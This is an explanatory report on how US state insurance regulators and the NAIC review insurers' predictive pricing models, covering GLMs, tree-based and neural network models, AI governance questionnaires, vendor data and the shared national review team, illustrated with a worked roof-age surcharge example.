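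A model with a bad roof factor can still produce a good plot, because old roofs will be spread across many of the 20 groups, where other houses dilute the error. The plot may also use the model's predictions, with a roof factor of 1.28, while the insurer charges customers using 1.50. The regulators anticipated this mismatch and wrote that a complete filing should include validation evidence for the rating plan as well as the model. A plot of actual and expected losses by roof age would be better for examining the roof factor, but the checklist includes it among the items that reviewers only sometimes need.

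The exhibits don't prove that 1.50 is wrong, because the estimate is uncertain. But the reviewer can argue that the insurer's own evidence points to 1.28 and that the insurer hasn't supported the difference. She could write an objection asking for the current factor, the reason for departing from the model, and the state's claims by roof age. If the answers are poor, the insurer may lower the factor, or the department may refuse it if state law allows.

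### How far a checklist takes a generalist

Much of that review didn't require anyone who could build a GLM. Hintikka, Darby and Stolyarov (2021), three actuaries from the Texas, Maine and Nevada insurance departments, presented a 28-question questionnaire that Maine uses for GLM filings. Insurers must describe every variable in ordinary language, supply the weights, p-values and confidence intervals, and justify any difference between the model's factors and the filed ones. An analyst could send the questionnaire to every insurer that files a GLM, and the answers would reveal the roof surcharge.

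Interpreting the answers takes more skill. The regulators acknowledged in the white paper that understanding how a GLM works "may take more than a casual introduction to statistics". The split between the two kinds of reviewer looks roughly like this:

| Part of the review | A trained generalist with a checklist can | A modeller is needed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Find missing descriptions and characteristics the state forbids | Whether two variables measure the same thing |
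| Weights and factors | Recalculate factors, spot ranges that include 1.00, and find unexplained changes | Whether overlap between variables makes a weight unreliable |
| Validation | Confirm that the insurer set data aside, and see where predictions miss | Whether the miss is larger than chance would produce |
| Design | Confirm that the insurer named its assumptions | Whether they suit the claims, and whether an important interaction is missing |
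| Premiums | Recalculate sample premiums and check them against the manual | Whether an odd result comes from the model or from a later adjustment |

A careful generalist can find some serious faults, such as a forbidden variable, a factor copied wrongly into the manual or an unexplained 17% increase, any of which can cost customers money. She is less likely to find a fault in a filing that includes every exhibit and has consistent numbers throughout.

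The system of levels makes this worse because a reviewer moves to Level 3 or 4 when she has a concern that the earlier answers didn't resolve, so she has to recognise the problem before asking the question that would expose it. The regulators had in mind a two-stage process, in which a first reader passes difficult material to "the appropriate review staff". But in some of the 19 states without a property and casualty actuary in 2020, the first reader may have had no such staff to pass it to.

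With data dredging, for example, p-values are at Level 1, but the list of rejected variables that helps a reviewer interpret them is at Level 4. The insurer's Level 1 description of how it selected its variables is a partial remedy, because it may include the number it considered. A department could require that number in every filing. This would take the insurer very little work, and a generalist who saw that the insurer had tried 600 variables and kept 15 would know to ask for help.

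A department with time for only one or two rounds of questions may never reach Level 4. The later checklist partly addresses this by moving some questions to the start. For example, it begins with a request for 100 anonymised records from the modelling data, whereas the white paper left a request for five to ten sample records until Level 4.

### Did the guidance change the law?

While regulators were drafting the white paper, insurers and their allies argued that it would create legal standards presented as advice. R.J. Lehmann of the R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, wrote that the draft proposed rating standards that no state's existing review process contained. He objected most to a passage telling regulators to ask for a modeller's "basic, causal understanding" of how each variable related to risk. The draft acknowledged that this went beyond the actuarial profession's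 standard on classifying risks. Lehmann thought causation was so hard to prove that the demand could make modelling untenable.

In March 2020, NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, argued that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts losses, and that an insurer does not have to show why the factor works. On this view, an insurer meets the standard by showing that old roofs go with higher losses, and only a legislature can ban roof age as a factor.

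NAMIC also objected to questions about proxies, which are variables that indirectly capture something else, such as race. It said the draft would introduce a "disparate impact" test, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. It argued that regulators who wanted such a test would have to use the formal process for making rules. It said the white paper was probably an "unpromulgated regulation", meaning a rule that officials apply without having properly adopted it.

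The regulators called for a "logical and intuitive" link between a variable and costs in an earlier draft, then changed this to a "rational" link in the revised draft. The R Street Institute (2020) welcomed the change because a sound variable can be counterintuitive. The NAIC defined a rational explanation in the glossary as a plausible account that an educated layperson could readily understand, and said it did not require strict proof of causation. Such an account would help a regulator defend an approved factor to a consumer, a legislator or a journalist, and would make her more confident that the correlation was not a fluke.

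The list of questions also became shorter. *Casualty Fellow's Comments on NAIC Proposed White Paper on Regulatory Review* (Gibson, 2019), written for the American Academy of Actuaries, responded to a first draft with 92 potential items. The final paper has 79. The regulators left guidance on disparate impact and on proxies for protected classes to possible future work. But they kept an instruction to check that outside data has no obvious correlation with protected classes, so NAMIC didn't get everything it wanted.

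In response to the legal objection, the regulators wrote that the paper was not intended to change the standards for approving rates and could not do so. They added that not every item was required for every filing and that each state would decide how to use the list. Their drafting group had also told R Street that regulators had been reviewing predictive models in depth for many years. R Street still feared that readers would take the paper as a call for stricter review of models that had served consumers well.

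The regulators have the stronger formal argument, because advice from the NAIC cannot make a rate unlawful. But a question can still put pressure on an insurer, particularly in a prior approval state, where the insurer may have to answer it before it can charge the new price. Guidance can also become more demanding over time. The white paper placed the rational explanation at Level 3, to be requested if a concern remained. The 2025 checklist lists it as "essential information", which the NAIC's team wants before it writes a full assessment, and the draft manual encourages states to update their filing requirements as new guidance appears. A state that does so is using its own powers, but insurers will reasonably feel that the advice has become a rule.

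The disagreement matters most when a variable predicts losses well but nobody can explain why. The white paper says only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate". If NAMIC is right about the courts, a department that examines the variable more closely and finds the statistics sound should approve it unless a law forbids it. State laws differ, and the white paper doesn't resolve the question for any state.

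Explanations are also easy to invent. Old roofs leak, so a surcharge sounds reasonable. If the model had given old roofs a discount, the insurer might have said that their owners expect claims to be refused and so file fewer. The American Academy of Actuaries preferred wording that tied a variable to expected losses and found "rational explanation" less precise. It returned to the point in a later letter (American Academy of Actuaries 2020). A loose standard is especially awkward where reviewers have little training, because two of them could disagree about whether the same explanation was rational. Explanations are more useful for noticing strange variables than as a pass-or-fail test.

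Lehmann proposed that regulators instead "focus on rates, not the models that produced them", which would spare them much of the technical work. They could watch the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Suppose an insurer aims for a loss ratio of 65% and charges owners of old roofs 1.50 times as much as others, but their claims cost only 1.28 times as much. The loss ratio for those owners will be about 56%, and a reviewer could see the overcharge without knowing anything about GLMs.

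But she would see an overcharge only after the claims came in, and for a small group it might take years to tell it from a lucky run of few claims. Looking at results is a good way to check a model review, but it reveals problems slowly when used instead of one.

Lehmann also worried that requests for raw data could create security risks and breach insurers' contracts with data suppliers. He suspected that regulators wanted to reproduce the models themselves. In the final paper, the request for data before and after cleaning is at Level 4 and covers aggregated figures. The regulators commented that most departments might never ask for it and had no plans to rebuild models, which is plausible given how few technical staff they have.

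### Fixed thresholds

A related complaint is that reviewers put too much faith in particular statistics. Jim Weiss, an actuary at ISO, which makes rating filings in every state, raised it at a Casualty Actuarial Society meeting. According to an article by James Lynch, reposted by the consumer group United Policyholders, Weiss said many people regard p-values as falsely precise. He added that there was "no universal metric for what makes an ideal model" and compared judging a model to scoring figure skating. Andrews, who was then reviewing filings for regulators at a consulting firm, replied that regulators understood p-values well but also looked at other measures.

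To illustrate Weiss's concern, suppose another characteristic has a weight of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.09. The factor is 1.16, the 95% range is about 0.97 to 1.39, and the p-value is just under 10%. A reviewer who required a p-value below 5% would make the insurer drop the variable, which is the same as using a factor of 1.00. Yet the data fit 1.16 better than 1.00. If there is also a good physical reason to expect higher losses, dropping the variable would probably make prices less accurate.

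In its white paper, the NAIC tells reviewers to question a p-value above 5%. It accepts that reasonable business judgement can sometimes justify a higher value, and that a stricter threshold may suit a model whose builders tried many variables. It also tells reviewers not to prescribe which statistic an insurer uses to measure correlation.

The 2025 checklist is more rigid and even prescribes the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. Most of that rigidity is about layout, which helps a small staff find the same number in the same place in every filing. The 10% highlight also helps, by flagging factors that need explanation without ruling them out. A department could still misuse such numbers, because an analyst working alone has little except the threshold to go on, whereas a modeller can tell when a variable with a p-value of 10% should stay in the model.

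## What can a reviewer do when a machine learning model cannot be read factor by factor?

A GLM with 20 characteristics, each with five levels, has only 81 numbers: one intercept and four weights for each characteristic, because the fifth level is the baseline. A reviewer could read them all in an afternoon and use them to work out any customer's price. An old roof has the same multiplier for everyone unless the insurer has added an interaction.

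The same 20 characteristics can combine in 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion, and a tree-based model may treat each combination differently. Checking them all at one price a second would take about three million years. Most combinations will never occur, since an insurer with a million policies can have customers in at most a million of them. But nobody can tell in advance which combination the next customer will have, and the insurer will charge her the price the model gives even if no past customer closely resembled her.

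A single decision tree works like a flow chart. The first question might be whether the roof is more than 20 years old, and the next whether the house is near brushland. Four rounds of questions lead to as many as 16 end points, each with its own predicted loss. One tree is easy to read, but insurers seldom use just one. To build a gradient boosting machine, software fits a first tree, fits a second to the first one's errors, adds a fraction of that correction to the prediction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. To build a random forest, it grows the trees separately and averages their predictions.

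A model with 1,000 trees, each with 16 end points, contains up to 16,000 predicted values. Roof age may appear in hundreds of those trees, with different conditions each time, so the model has no single roof factor for a reviewer to compare with the insurer's price.

State regulators ask insurers for tests and plots that describe how a model behaves, and they have begun to examine how insurers control their own models.

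### Additive and penalised models

A task force of state regulators adopted a manual for model reviews on 4 November 2025. The revised checklists, in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), cover generalised linear models (GLMs), penalised regression, tree-based models and neural networks. The penalised regression group, which also includes additive models, is the most similar to GLMs and the easiest to review.

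A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

While a GLM might raise the price by 2% for each year of a roof's age, a GAM can leave it flat for 15 years and then raise it steeply. The reviewer can still look at the roof curve by itself and ask whether its shape makes sense. The main problem is "concurvity", where other curves in the model can almost reproduce the roof curve, so the reviewer can't tell from the data which characteristic is responsible. The NAIC asks for a table that measures concurvity.

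Penalised regression keeps the weights but discourages large ones. In the version known as the lasso, software looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

where λ, the penalty, is a number the modeller chooses. Suppose the weight for an old roof would be 0.25 without a penalty, which gives a factor of 1.28. A moderate penalty might shrink the weight to 0.18, for a factor of 1.20, and a heavy one might remove the surcharge altogether. The modeller's choice of λ therefore changes what customers pay, and the NAIC wants to know its value and how the insurer chose it.

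Ordinary p-values don't apply to these models, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. The insurer can instead refit the model on at least 100 random resamples of its data and show how much each weight varies, or compare the weights across at least five periods. It can also fit an ordinary GLM with the same variables and report its p-values. A generalist would find this last option the most familiar, but it tests a different model from the one the insurer will use.

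### Three ways to describe a tree-based model

Suppose a tree-based model predicts these annual losses for four kinds of house, and half the houses in each area have old roofs:

| Location | New roof | Old roof |
|---|---|---|
| Near brushland (20% of houses) | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Elsewhere (80% of houses) | $1,000 | $1,050 |

With two characteristics, a reviewer can simply read the table. With 20 she can't, and has to rely on summaries.

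A variable importance plot ranks characteristics by how much they contribute to the model, so roof age might rank third out of 20. The plot helps a reviewer notice something odd, such as a purchased consumer score in first place, but it doesn't show whether an old roof raises or lowers the price, or for which customers it does so. The NAIC also asks insurers to explain why they kept the variables at the bottom of the ranking.

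To make a partial dependence plot, software sets every roof to new in the data and averages the model's predictions, then does the same with old roofs. Here the average rises from $1,000 to $1,160 (0.2 × $1,600 + 0.8 × $1,050). The plot shows a 16% increase, but the increase is 60% for owners near brushland and 5% for everyone else. If an old roof raised predictions by 30% for half the houses and lowered them by 30% for the other half, the line would be flat and the roof would seem not to matter.

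The method can also average over houses that don't exist, such as a five-year-old house with a 40-year-old roof. A related method, accumulated local effects, reduces this problem by measuring how predictions change when a factor changes slightly, using only real houses whose value for that factor is already close.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a pricing model, they divide the difference between one customer's prediction and the average prediction among her characteristics. The value for characteristic i is

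φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of characteristics, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the characteristics in S are known. The formula adds the characteristics in every possible order and averages the change that i makes.

In the example, the average prediction is $1,080, so a house with an old roof near brushland is $520 above average. Learning about the roof first raises the prediction by $80, to $1,160. Learning the location first raises it to $1,300, and the roof then adds $300. The roof's Shapley value is the average of $80 and $300, or $190, and the location's is the remaining $330. For a house with an old roof away from brushland, the roof's value is only $52.50. A plot of these values for many houses would show two clusters, which would prompt a reviewer to ask what separates them.

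The NAIC requires at least one plot for every variable, with commentary on why the pattern is reasonable, but lets the insurer choose among partial dependence, accumulated local effects and Shapley plots. An insurer can therefore satisfy the checklist with a plot that hides the 60% surcharge. A reviewer who suspects an interaction could ask for separate plots by location, but she has to suspect the right interaction, and twenty characteristics form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

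All of these methods describe the model's predictions, which may be wrong. The roof's Shapley value is $190 even if the $1,600 figure is based on three unlucky fires. To detect that problem, the reviewer would have to compare predicted and actual losses for homes with old roofs near brushland, using claims the modeller had set aside. As with GLMs, the NAIC expects plots of actual and expected losses only sometimes, and only for single variables.

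Insurers also have to plot the model's error falling as they add trees. The checklist doesn't specify which data to use, which matters because a gradient boosting machine's error on the claims used to build it will normally keep falling even as the model begins to fit chance patterns. Its error on claims set aside falls and then starts to rise, and the modeller should have stopped adding trees at that turning point.

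Reviewers can use some exhibits with any model. Insurers supply a histogram of premium changes in 5% steps, descriptions of the customers with the largest increases and decreases, and worked premium calculations for ten sample customers. A generalist can start with a customer whose premium would jump and ask why. This gives her a fair chance of finding a fault that causes a large change. Her chance is much lower if the insurer is new and has no old premiums to compare, or if the fault was already in the previous model.

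### What insurers said they could not supply

In July 2025 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group for home, car and business insurers, objected to parts of the draft checklists. Regulators had asked for the same spreadsheet of current, indicated and proposed factors for tree-based models as for GLMs. APCIA said that no tree in a new model corresponds to a particular tree in the old one, so there is no "current factor" to enter. It also said that insurers don't adjust these models by hand as they do GLMs, so the indicated and proposed columns would always match and submitting them would be "practical but meaningless".

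APCIA's reasoning is sound, but it implies that reviewers lose a check. In a GLM filing, someone with no statistical training could question a roof factor of 1.50 because the model indicated 1.28. A tree-based filing shows no such gap, so a reviewer has to look inside the model to find a surcharge that the claims don't support.

APCIA also said a table of every possible combination was no more feasible for trees than for GLMs. This comparison is weaker, because a reviewer doesn't need the table for a GLM. She can calculate every price in the table from 81 numbers, whereas the only short substitutes for a tree-based model are plots that omit information. APCIA accepted that insurers could hand over every tree and its rules, but questioned what the NAIC would do with them. A person would learn little from reading 15,000 if-then splits. A modeller could load them into software and calculate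 the price for any customer, so the file is useful only to a department that has a modeller.

In their revised checklist for tree-based models, regulators ask insurers to document differences between indicated and selected factors "if applicable". Their example is a model that sorts policies into tiers, after which the insurer calculates a factor for each tier. A reviewer can check those factors against claims much as she would in a GLM, but she still can't see why the model put a particular house in its tier.

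Insurers can now give auditors a complete record as the table of combinations, diagrams of every tree, or a full set of splitting rules. Regulators only sometimes need to ask for this record. By default, insurers supply a diagram of the first tree in each model, which illustrates the method but gives almost no information about anyone's price.

APCIA got its way on some other points. It had argued that p-values are not always useful, and the revised GLM checklist allows any one of five ways to show that a variable matters. Regulators also dropped a request for the whole modelling team's credentials and asked instead for those of the lead modeller and the reviewing actuary.

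### Neural networks and photographs of roofs

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the individual weights mean nothing to a human reader. APCIA expected any "factors" taken from a neural network to be even less meaningful than those from trees. The neural network checklist therefore focuses on the network's results, especially for networks that classify images. An insurer might use such a network to judge a roof's condition from an aerial photograph, then consider the result in setting prices.

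Suppose the insurer tests such a network on 1,000 roofs, of which 100 are in poor condition. The network flags 120 roofs, 80 of which are in poor condition. Its accuracy is 94%, but a network that never flagged any roof would score 90%. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of poor roofs that the network flagged (80%), and precision is the share of flagged roofs that were in poor condition (67%). Forty owners of sound roofs would wrongly face a surcharge.

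The insurer has to provide these figures and a table of right and wrong classifications, known as a confusion matrix. Connor Meyer, an actuarial analyst at the Minnesota Department of Commerce, pointed out that the draft asked for the matrix only on test data and suggested adding holdout data. The revised text includes his suggestion.

Regulators also want ten examples each of the worst scores, the false alarms and the missed cases, with an explanation of each. For images, the explanations are Grad-CAM pictures, which highlight the parts of the photograph that most influenced the result. If the highlighted area is a shadow or a tarpaulin on the neighbour's garage, a reviewer can see the mistake without any mathematics. Regulators ask in which season the insurer took the photographs, how old they are, who labelled the training images and how often the labellers agreed. The age of the photographs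 matters because an owner who has since replaced her roof may be paying a premium based on the old one.

The insurer must also disclose whether it compared the network's results with an independent source, such as a roof inspection. Such a comparison is probably the best evidence in the filing, because an inspector can determine whether a roof is in poor condition. A network that predicts losses directly is harder to check, because no inspection can establish what a house should cost to insure.

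For tree-based models, the NAIC still asks for a rational explanation of every variable. The data section of the neural network checklist has no such item, and an insurer probably could not give such an explanation for each pixel in an image.

### Examining the insurer's controls

An insurance department can also ask how an insurer decides which models to use, who tests them, and what happens when something goes wrong. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a template that states can issue under their own names. The bulletin restates that existing insurance law applies to AI and sets out what regulators expect an insurer's written AI governance programme to cover, including testing and the oversight of vendors. AI developers' safety frameworks are similar to these written programmes.

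In December 2025 Hawaii became the 25th state to adopt the bulletin, according to InsureReinsure. The bulletin is guidance, however, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* noted that it "carries no authority". It also does not formally define bias or harm.

Regulators wrote a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to find out what insurers actually do. They later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* gives the purpose of each of its four parts, called exhibits, and a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* describes the version revised after the pilot.

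| Exhibit | What regulators ask for | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A: use of AI | An inventory of models, with the types that directly affect consumers or could materially affect the insurer's finances | Whether the models work |
| B: governance | The insurer's AI programme, including how it explains results and oversees bought models | Whether staff follow the programme |
| C: high-risk models | Each model's purpose, type, development, risks and limitations | Whether the insurer has found the important limitations |
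| D: data | The types of data used, how the insurer uses them, and which models rely on them | Whether a permitted variable stands in for a forbidden one |

Writing the questions was slow. Regulators set aside half a day in December 2025 to edit the second version in public, but NOLHGA (2026), an association of life and health insurance guaranty funds, reported that they had time only for the instructions, Exhibit A and the pilot plan. Trade groups criticized the project, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

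*NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported in February 2026 that regulators expected at least nine states to take part in the pilot. Twelve took part from March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation*, a guide for insurers from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warned that some states could make participation mandatory. Some states added the pilot's questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately.

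The pilot was due to end in September, though PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that some states might not finish by the 30th. The NAIC planned to hold two rounds of public comment on new drafts and then vote on the final version at its autumn meeting.

Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in mid-September that the pilot had been widened to cover machine learning. The NAIC's new guidance treats GLMs as an example of machine learning, but regulators can stop after Exhibit A if they think it appropriate. Stopping there is sensible for an insurer that uses only GLMs, provided somebody reviews those models when the insurer files its rates.

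The findings that regulators reported in August and September mostly concern the questionnaire. For example, insurers needed clearer definitions, and regulators needed to ask explicitly for a model inventory. The NAIC's summary contains no example of a faulty model or a changed price, possibly because regulators planned to use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential. Without such examples, the pilot is not yet evidence that reviewing controls finds faults.

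### Does a review of controls need less expertise?

Checking whether an insurer follows its own monitoring policy takes less modelling expertise than checking the model, at least to begin with. Suppose the policy is to compare predicted and actual claims every month and investigate if they differ by more than 10%. An examiner can ask for twelve monthly reports, see that claims in March were 14% off, and ask who investigated and what they did. If nobody did anything, she has found a failure without examining the model. Insurance departments employ far more financial examiners than actuaries, so many more of their staff can do this than can check a model.

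She would have more trouble judging the policy itself. If the insurer had set the threshold at 30%, an examiner with no statistical training might not know that this was too lax. She also might not realize that a total within 10% can hide one group being overcharged by 40% and another being undercharged.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, described other weaknesses to regulators in August 2026. According to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he said that insurers with identical written policies may govern their models very differently, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence. He suggested that insurers should be able to give an example of a person challenging a model's result, changing it or stopping the process. An examiner in any state could ask for such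 an example, and an insurer that couldn't give one from the past two years would need to explain why.

Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing. Imsirovic said he had mostly heard about them in conversation and hadn't seen much documentation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human was "in the loop". Human involvement achieves little unless the person has the time, information and authority to disagree with the model.

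Reviewing newer systems takes other skills. If an insurer lets an AI agent route or pay claims, an examiner has to check what the agent can access, whether the insurer logs its actions and whether staff can reverse them. This is closer to auditing computer systems than to actuarial work. The pilot states received training, and Rodriguez said one aim of the pilot was to find out where regulators needed more. The states had planned to meet monthly, but the work took more time than expected, and Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, said they had met nearly weekly.

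Even a skilled examiner who reviews an insurer's controls can miss a bad price, because an insurer can follow an excellent process and still produce one. The 60% roof surcharge might pass a model committee, an independent validation team and an annual audit if all three looked at the 16% average. The examiner would then record that the process had worked.

The questionnaire also depends on how the insurer classifies its own models. Under the revised instructions, a regulator can either set the threshold for which models are important enough to report or let the insurer use its own threshold and disclose it. If the insurer uses its own, the regulator may never see a model that the insurer wrongly considers minor. One protection is that regulators focus on a model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so an impressive policy document should not make a dangerous model look safe.

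A rate reviewer in a prior approval state can refuse a price before anyone pays it, while an examiner usually arrives when the models are already in use. If the examiner finds a weak governance programme, that does not by itself show that any rate broke the law. Reviewing controls is a good way to decide which insurers and models deserve a closer look. A department can do this without a modeller, but it needs one for the closer look.

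### What consumer advocates want

Birny Birnbaum, who runs a consumer group called the Center for Economic Justice, wanted rules against proxy discrimination, the use of stand-ins for characteristics such as race, but the model bulletin does not address it. *Switching Sides* (Hilton 2025) quotes Birnbaum as calling the bulletin "devoid of any actual guidance" and summing up its message to insurers as "obey the law". An examiner with little training needs a standard for deciding whether an insurer's test for discrimination is good enough, and the bulletin does not provide one.

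Kathleen Birrane, the bulletin's main author and then Maryland's insurance commissioner, replied that regulators fundamentally disagree about proxy discrimination, so a bulletin that addressed it would not have passed. She called the document "not the last word, just the next word". Birnbaum blamed her for the slow progress and noted that she had come from a law firm with an insurance practice and later returned to the firm. Birrane said she had stayed as commissioner two years longer than planned because she believed in the work, and that she already had a great practice before taking the job.

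Her political point is plausible, given how many states later adopted the bulletin. But it doesn't resolve Birnbaum's practical one, because the bulletin sets no standard and examiners still have to find their own.

Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University, told regulators in March 2025 that consumers had gained no specific rights or guidelines on AI since the NAIC adopted its principles in 2020. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, said consumers had rights under existing law but agreed that "we must go faster" (Hilton, 2025, *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*). The life insurers' trade association wanted regulators to assess the bulletin's results before considering new requirements. Humphreys disagreed and said regulators would act when they saw a need.

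Regulators were still divided that September. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, called for model laws or regulations on AI, while Ommen thought it premature to go further before regulators understood what insurers were doing. Ommen's argument would be stronger if there were a set date for reporting findings from the evaluation tool.

### Models and data that insurers buy

Many insurers buy scores or whole models from vendors and may not know how they work. Imsirovic suggested asking whether the insurer understands how the system behaves, can test and challenge it, and could replace it. The answers depend heavily on the contract, and rights to test a vendor's model or be told about updates can be hard to obtain. A vendor's update can also change how a model behaves without any change by the insurer. If many insurers use the same vendor, one fault can affect all their customers.

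Pennsylvania's reviewers found that when a vendor can't return information about a customer, some insurers put her in a class called "unknown" and give that class its own rating factor. Michael McKenney, who represented Pennsylvania at the NAIC meeting in November 2025, said the cause could be a misspelled name or a vendor's computer being down. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of the policies. In another, the insurer proposed a rate for customers whose territory was unknown that was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for known territory, and removed it only after the department raised the issue three times.

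A factor of 1.00 for these customers is often not neutral. Suppose an insurer introduces a new score and the average factor is 0.90. To collect the same total premium, it raises the base rate by about 11%. A customer with a factor of 1.00 gets no discount to offset the increase, so she pays about 11% more because a vendor couldn't find her. Pennsylvania's remedy is to use the average factor, here 0.90, whenever an unknown class is justified.

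The reviewers didn't need to understand the vendor's model to find these faults. They looked at who received which factor and asked why, which a generalist can do for any model. But this checking still takes staff, and another participant said some states were catching these problems while others didn't have the manpower. McKenney wanted common limits on the share of unknown customers, so that departments wouldn't have to argue about it in each filing. Missouri's representative thought the states were unlikely to agree on one answer, and APCIA's Norman Niami cautioned against writing rules based on extreme cases.

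Regulators have also been working on a registration system for companies that supply data and models to insurers. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* predicted a draft model law in 2026. By that autumn the NAIC had a registration framework. It had also used the framework's definition of a third party in the evaluation supplement and added a question about how insurers oversee the models they buy. A model law would bind vendors only in states that enacted it.

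Registration could save small departments a lot of work if many states could use the answers a vendor gave to one. Reviewers would also need the vendor's test results, notice of updates and a right to ask questions, because a register of only names and addresses would help them little.

### Testing after a model is in use

Regulators approve a model at one moment, but customers, repair costs and vendors' software keep changing. Connecticut, which issued its own version of the model bulletin in February 2024, has proposed going further by requiring insurers to keep testing their AI and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026). California, at an earlier stage, was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California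 Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

Continuing tests work well for claims handling. An insurer can have a person recheck 200 of last month's automated decisions and know within days how many were wrong. Testing a price takes longer because losses are rare and uneven. Suppose a model predicts 100 claims a year from a group of 2,000 homeowners, but the true average is 80, so they pay about 25% too much. Chance alone would typically move the annual count by about ten claims, so a count of 80 would be a fairly clear warning. In a quarterly test, the insurer would expect 25 claims and see about 20, a difference that chance often produces. A department that requires quarterly testing could therefore receive four clean reports in a year on a model that overcharged these homeowners throughout, unless someone added the quarters together.

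## How far does a shared national review team make up for small state staffs?

A department that has no modeller can use the NAIC's team, which examines insurers' pricing models for state reviewers free of charge and stores its reports in a database for regulators. Insurers often file much the same model in many states, so this could save a lot of work. If 30 departments each spend a week on one model, they use 30 weeks of scarce staff time to learn the same things, and some departments have nobody who could learn them.

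The shared national team gives a small department much of the technical analysis it lacks. But the department still has to make the decision, and the team can't review every model.

### How the team began

In spring 2018 a group of regulators was working on a proposal to help states review complex home and car insurance models, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report 2018 Spring National Meeting* (2018). That April the NAIC's executive committee told management to find out what skills and how many people the work would need, and management recommended building expertise gradually. In 2019 existing NAIC staff drafted an agreement for states to sign, worked out a review process with a consulting actuary, and built a database.

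According to Actuarial Review, Dorothy Andrews, who works on the team, estimated in 2024 that more than half of the states used it. The NAIC doesn't publish a list of states that have signed the agreement, though a state may reveal that it has. Signing is weak evidence of use, because the agreement doesn't oblige a state to request anything. Some departments sign in case their own modelling expert resigns.

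### From request to decision

When an analyst in a state with no property and casualty actuary receives a homeowners filing with a new GLM, she checks the database to see whether the team has already reviewed that model for another state. If it has, she can read the report the same day. If not, she collects the documents on the NAIC's checklist from the insurer and sends them to the team with any questions of her own. A draft manual that the NAIC released for comment in June 2025 makes states responsible for this step, because a complete file at the start should save the team from writing an extra report.

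NAIC staff look at how complex the model is and reply to the state analyst within two business days with a date. She can accept it or withdraw her request. Staff then write a confidential technical report. The analyst decides which of the issues in it matter under her state's law, turns them into objections and sends them to the insurer.

When the insurer's answers arrive, the state regulator can pass them to the team, which aims to review them within 30 days. When the team schedules its first review, it also reserves two slots for follow-up reviews, which it postpones if the insurer answers late. If high- or medium-priority questions remain, the state arranges a call with the insurer. The state then approves or refuses the filing.

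The team has no regulatory authority. It doesn't write objections or recommend that a state accept or reject a model or any variable in it. In December 2025 Christian Citarella of New Hampshire, who chairs the regulators' actuarial task force, publicly corrected a consulting firm that had referred in a webinar to the team's "acceptance" of its model. He said the team doesn't accept, approve or endorse models, according to NAIC minutes.

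The team also does not separately analyze whether a model's variables correlate with characteristics the law forbids insurers to use, or whether the model has a disparate impact. A state that wants those tests has to arrange them itself. This is a serious gap for a small department, because testing for racial disparities takes statistical skill and a way to determine or estimate customers' race, which insurers' files may not record.

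### Why the state still needs a capable reader

Suppose the team reports that an insurer filed a roof factor of 1.50 when its model indicated 1.28. The insurer replies that it blended the model's estimate with claims data from a neighbouring state. The team can comment on the statistics in a follow-up review, but someone in the state's insurance department has to decide whether the remaining difference is unfair discrimination under state law. Citarella said two regulators could read the same report and reach different decisions because their laws differ.

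The agreement sets out the same division of labour in legal terms. The state acknowledges that the report does not replace its own judgement. The NAIC supplies the report "as is" and accepts no liability for losses the state suffers by relying on it. If the department wants to use the report in a hearing, it must notify the NAIC and reimburse its reasonable expenses. In return, the NAIC promises its best efforts to provide guidance and assistance, but not necessarily a witness. A department that refuses a rate because of a report would be wise to have someone of its own who can explain the reasoning under questioning.

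The reader of a report also has to recognise a serious finding. At the December meeting, Larry Steinert of Indiana asked whether the team notifies regulators when it finds a fundamental flaw. Andrews answered that the team documents every issue in its report, which it posts to the database. The NAIC also sends a monthly email about new reports. But a reviewer in another state who has already approved the same model has to notice the email, open the report and realise that it affects her earlier decision. A separate warning about the worst faults would take very little work.

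This doesn't require someone who can build a GLM. A trained generalist could probably do it for a conventional model, with the team's help on the harder answers. A department that signed the agreement in case its only expert left is in a worse position, because it will start relying on the reports just after losing the person best able to use them.

### How the team rations its time

The draft manual refers to "limited NAIC resources" and sets out who gets help first.

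| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Review models from the 20 largest insurance groups, and from vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states | Concentrate on the companies with the greatest impact |
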